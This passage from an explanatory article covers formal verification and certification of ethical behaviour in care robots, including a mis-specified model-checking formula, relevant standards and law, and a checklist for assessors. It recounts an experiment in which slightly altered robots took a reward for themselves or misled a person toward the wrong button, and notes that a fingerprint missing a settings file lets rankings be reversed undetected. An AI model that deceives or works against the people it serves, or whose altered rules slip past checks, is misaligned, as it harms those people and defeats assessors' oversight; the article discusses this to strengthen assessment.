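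This prevents copying errors and stale results, which are real problems. But it can't correct a formula that doesn't match its description. One of the 17 properties is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot switch to its cautious mode. The printed formula is

P ≥ 1 [ F (rad = 1 & sw = 1) ],

which means that every mission, with probability 1, at some point has warning-level radiation while the robot is in cautious mode. A mission that meets no radiation breaks this rule although the robot has done nothing wrong. At the rates in the printed model, each move has a 99% chance of avoiding a forbidden zone and then a 90% chance of a safe reading. About 63% of missions therefore complete all four moves without a single raised reading, so the formula is false.

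A formula closer to the description is G(rad = 1 ⇒ F sw ≥ 1), which means that the robot leaves normal mode after any warning. This could fail too, because in the printed model PRISM chooses at random whether the navigator or the safety controller acts next. The robot can therefore move on and get a safe reading before the controller has reacted to the warning. Either the model is wrong or the real robot needs a guarantee that the controller reacts first. An assessor who saw only the sub-claim in words would miss both problems.

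In the parts of the framework that Abeywickrama and colleagues have yet to build, a claim would reopen when a monitor detects a false assumption or when confidence falls below a threshold. After an update, the developers would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use the estimated cost of each item of evidence to decide what to redo first. The case study does not yet show how well this would work on a robot in service.

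Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that the robot should check whether it is still within the limits the regulator approved. It would compare its condition with a description of its parts and with limits taken from the safety case. For example, if a sensor that normally reports 20 times a second drops to ten, the robot could alert the operator and stop relying on it. They call this "self-certification", which is an unfortunate name because the robot could only detect that its certificate may no longer apply, not issue a new one.

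### What standards and law require

No law or standard discussed here makes a formal proof of ethical behaviour a condition of approval. Fisher, Collins and colleagues wrote in 2018 that standards generally ignored autonomy, with BS 8611 as one of the few exceptions. IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7009 have appeared since then. The three standards cover different matters:

- BS 8611, which now has a 2023 edition, helps designers identify ethical hazards and reduce the risks from them.
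- IEEE 7001 deals with transparency. It covers what a system should make available to groups such as users, certifiers and accident investigators.
- IEEE 7009 deals with fail-safe design, which matters for a robot whose fallback must do more than stop.

A proof can be useful evidence under each of these. For example, a verifier could show that a care robot's fallback always leads to a call, or give a certifier the formulas and counterexamples. But the standards don't supply the ethical rules to prove, and assessors have no agreed scale for judging how much credit a proof deserves.

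In civil aviation, a supplement to the software standard DO-178C lets developers use formal analysis in place of some testing. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends formal methods at its most demanding level. These precedents are more helpful for a requirement such as "never move while the patient is holding the arm" than for "respect the patient's wishes", because the standards are written for requirements that engineers can already state.

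The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and testing against metrics chosen in advance. A provider can include a proof in the documentation, but it doesn't replace these duties. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The later date would probably apply to a care robot sold as a medical device.

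Regulators in some industries may ask for more. In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States jointly published principles for AI that cover human factors, system design and documentation throughout a system's life. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that their framework fits these principles, but this is their own assessment, not an approval by any of the regulators.

Fisher, Collins and colleagues stress that certification is a legal judgement, not a scientific one. A certificate shows that an authority considers the risk acceptable, so it can't supply evidence that a proof or trial did not provide.

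### Misleading claims of verification

A manufacturer could describe the care robot as "formally verified to behave ethically". This would be misleading even if the proof were perfect, because it omits the rules, the formal model and the source of the annotations. A more honest statement would be: "Version 2.1 of the reasoner reports every missed dose within 30 minutes, provided that the robot correctly recognises the patient's answers and the nurse's phone is working. We verified this by model checking against the rules agreed in March." A buyer can find out whether these conditions hold in their own home.

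Someone can also change a machine's priorities after the proof. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes an experiment in which a small humanoid robot played a person choosing between two buttons without knowing which was correct. A second robot knew the answer, predicted where the "person" was going and pointed to the right button if necessary. After a very small change to how it valued outcomes, the second robot ignored the person and took the reward for itself. Another small change made it steer the person to the wrong button.

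The robot needed the same ability to predict people's behaviour to help, compete or mislead. A proof that it always chooses the option it values most would hold for the helpful robot and both altered versions. The misleading version would fail a check of a property about the person, such as "never point to the wrong button", if someone repeated that check. The competitive version might still pass, since it can win without pointing anywhere.

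A digital fingerprint helps only if it covers the right files. If the ethical ranking is in a settings file and the fingerprint covers only the program, someone could reverse the ranking without changing the fingerprint. The assessor should also keep a separate copy of the fingerprint, because a manufacturer that changes the ranking can easily publish a new fingerprint.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider a similar technical remedy, in which a secure server authenticates the robot's ethical rules and disables the robot if they don't match. They doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and conclude that preventing such misuse requires regulation and law. They also claim that without these, developing ethical robots will increase the risk of malpractice. Their experiment doesn't establish that, since it shows only that the change is easy, not how often anyone would make it. But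 it is a good reason to ask who can alter a verified machine.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who receives a proof about a machine's ethical behaviour could ask its supplier:

1. Which sub-claim does the proof support, and what evidence supports the others?
2. What does each formula mean in ordinary language, according to someone who didn't write it?
3. Who agreed to the rules, and did they include people who bear the risks without choosing the machine?
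4. Which property should fail on this model, and did the tool report that it failed?
5. Did the check cover the program that runs on the machine, a translation of it or a simplified model?
6. What can people do in the formal model, and what have they done in trials that the model doesn't allow?
7. Where do the annotations come from, and how often are they wrong for people like those who will use this machine?
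8. What did the failed checks reveal, and what did the developers change as a result?
9. What does the machine do when an assumption turns out to be false, and who finds out?
10. Who can change the rules, rankings and thresholds, and does the fingerprint cover all of them?
11. Which evidence expires after a software update or a move to another home?
12. If the supplier gives a figure for confidence, who estimated the inputs, and how much does the result change if they are wrong?
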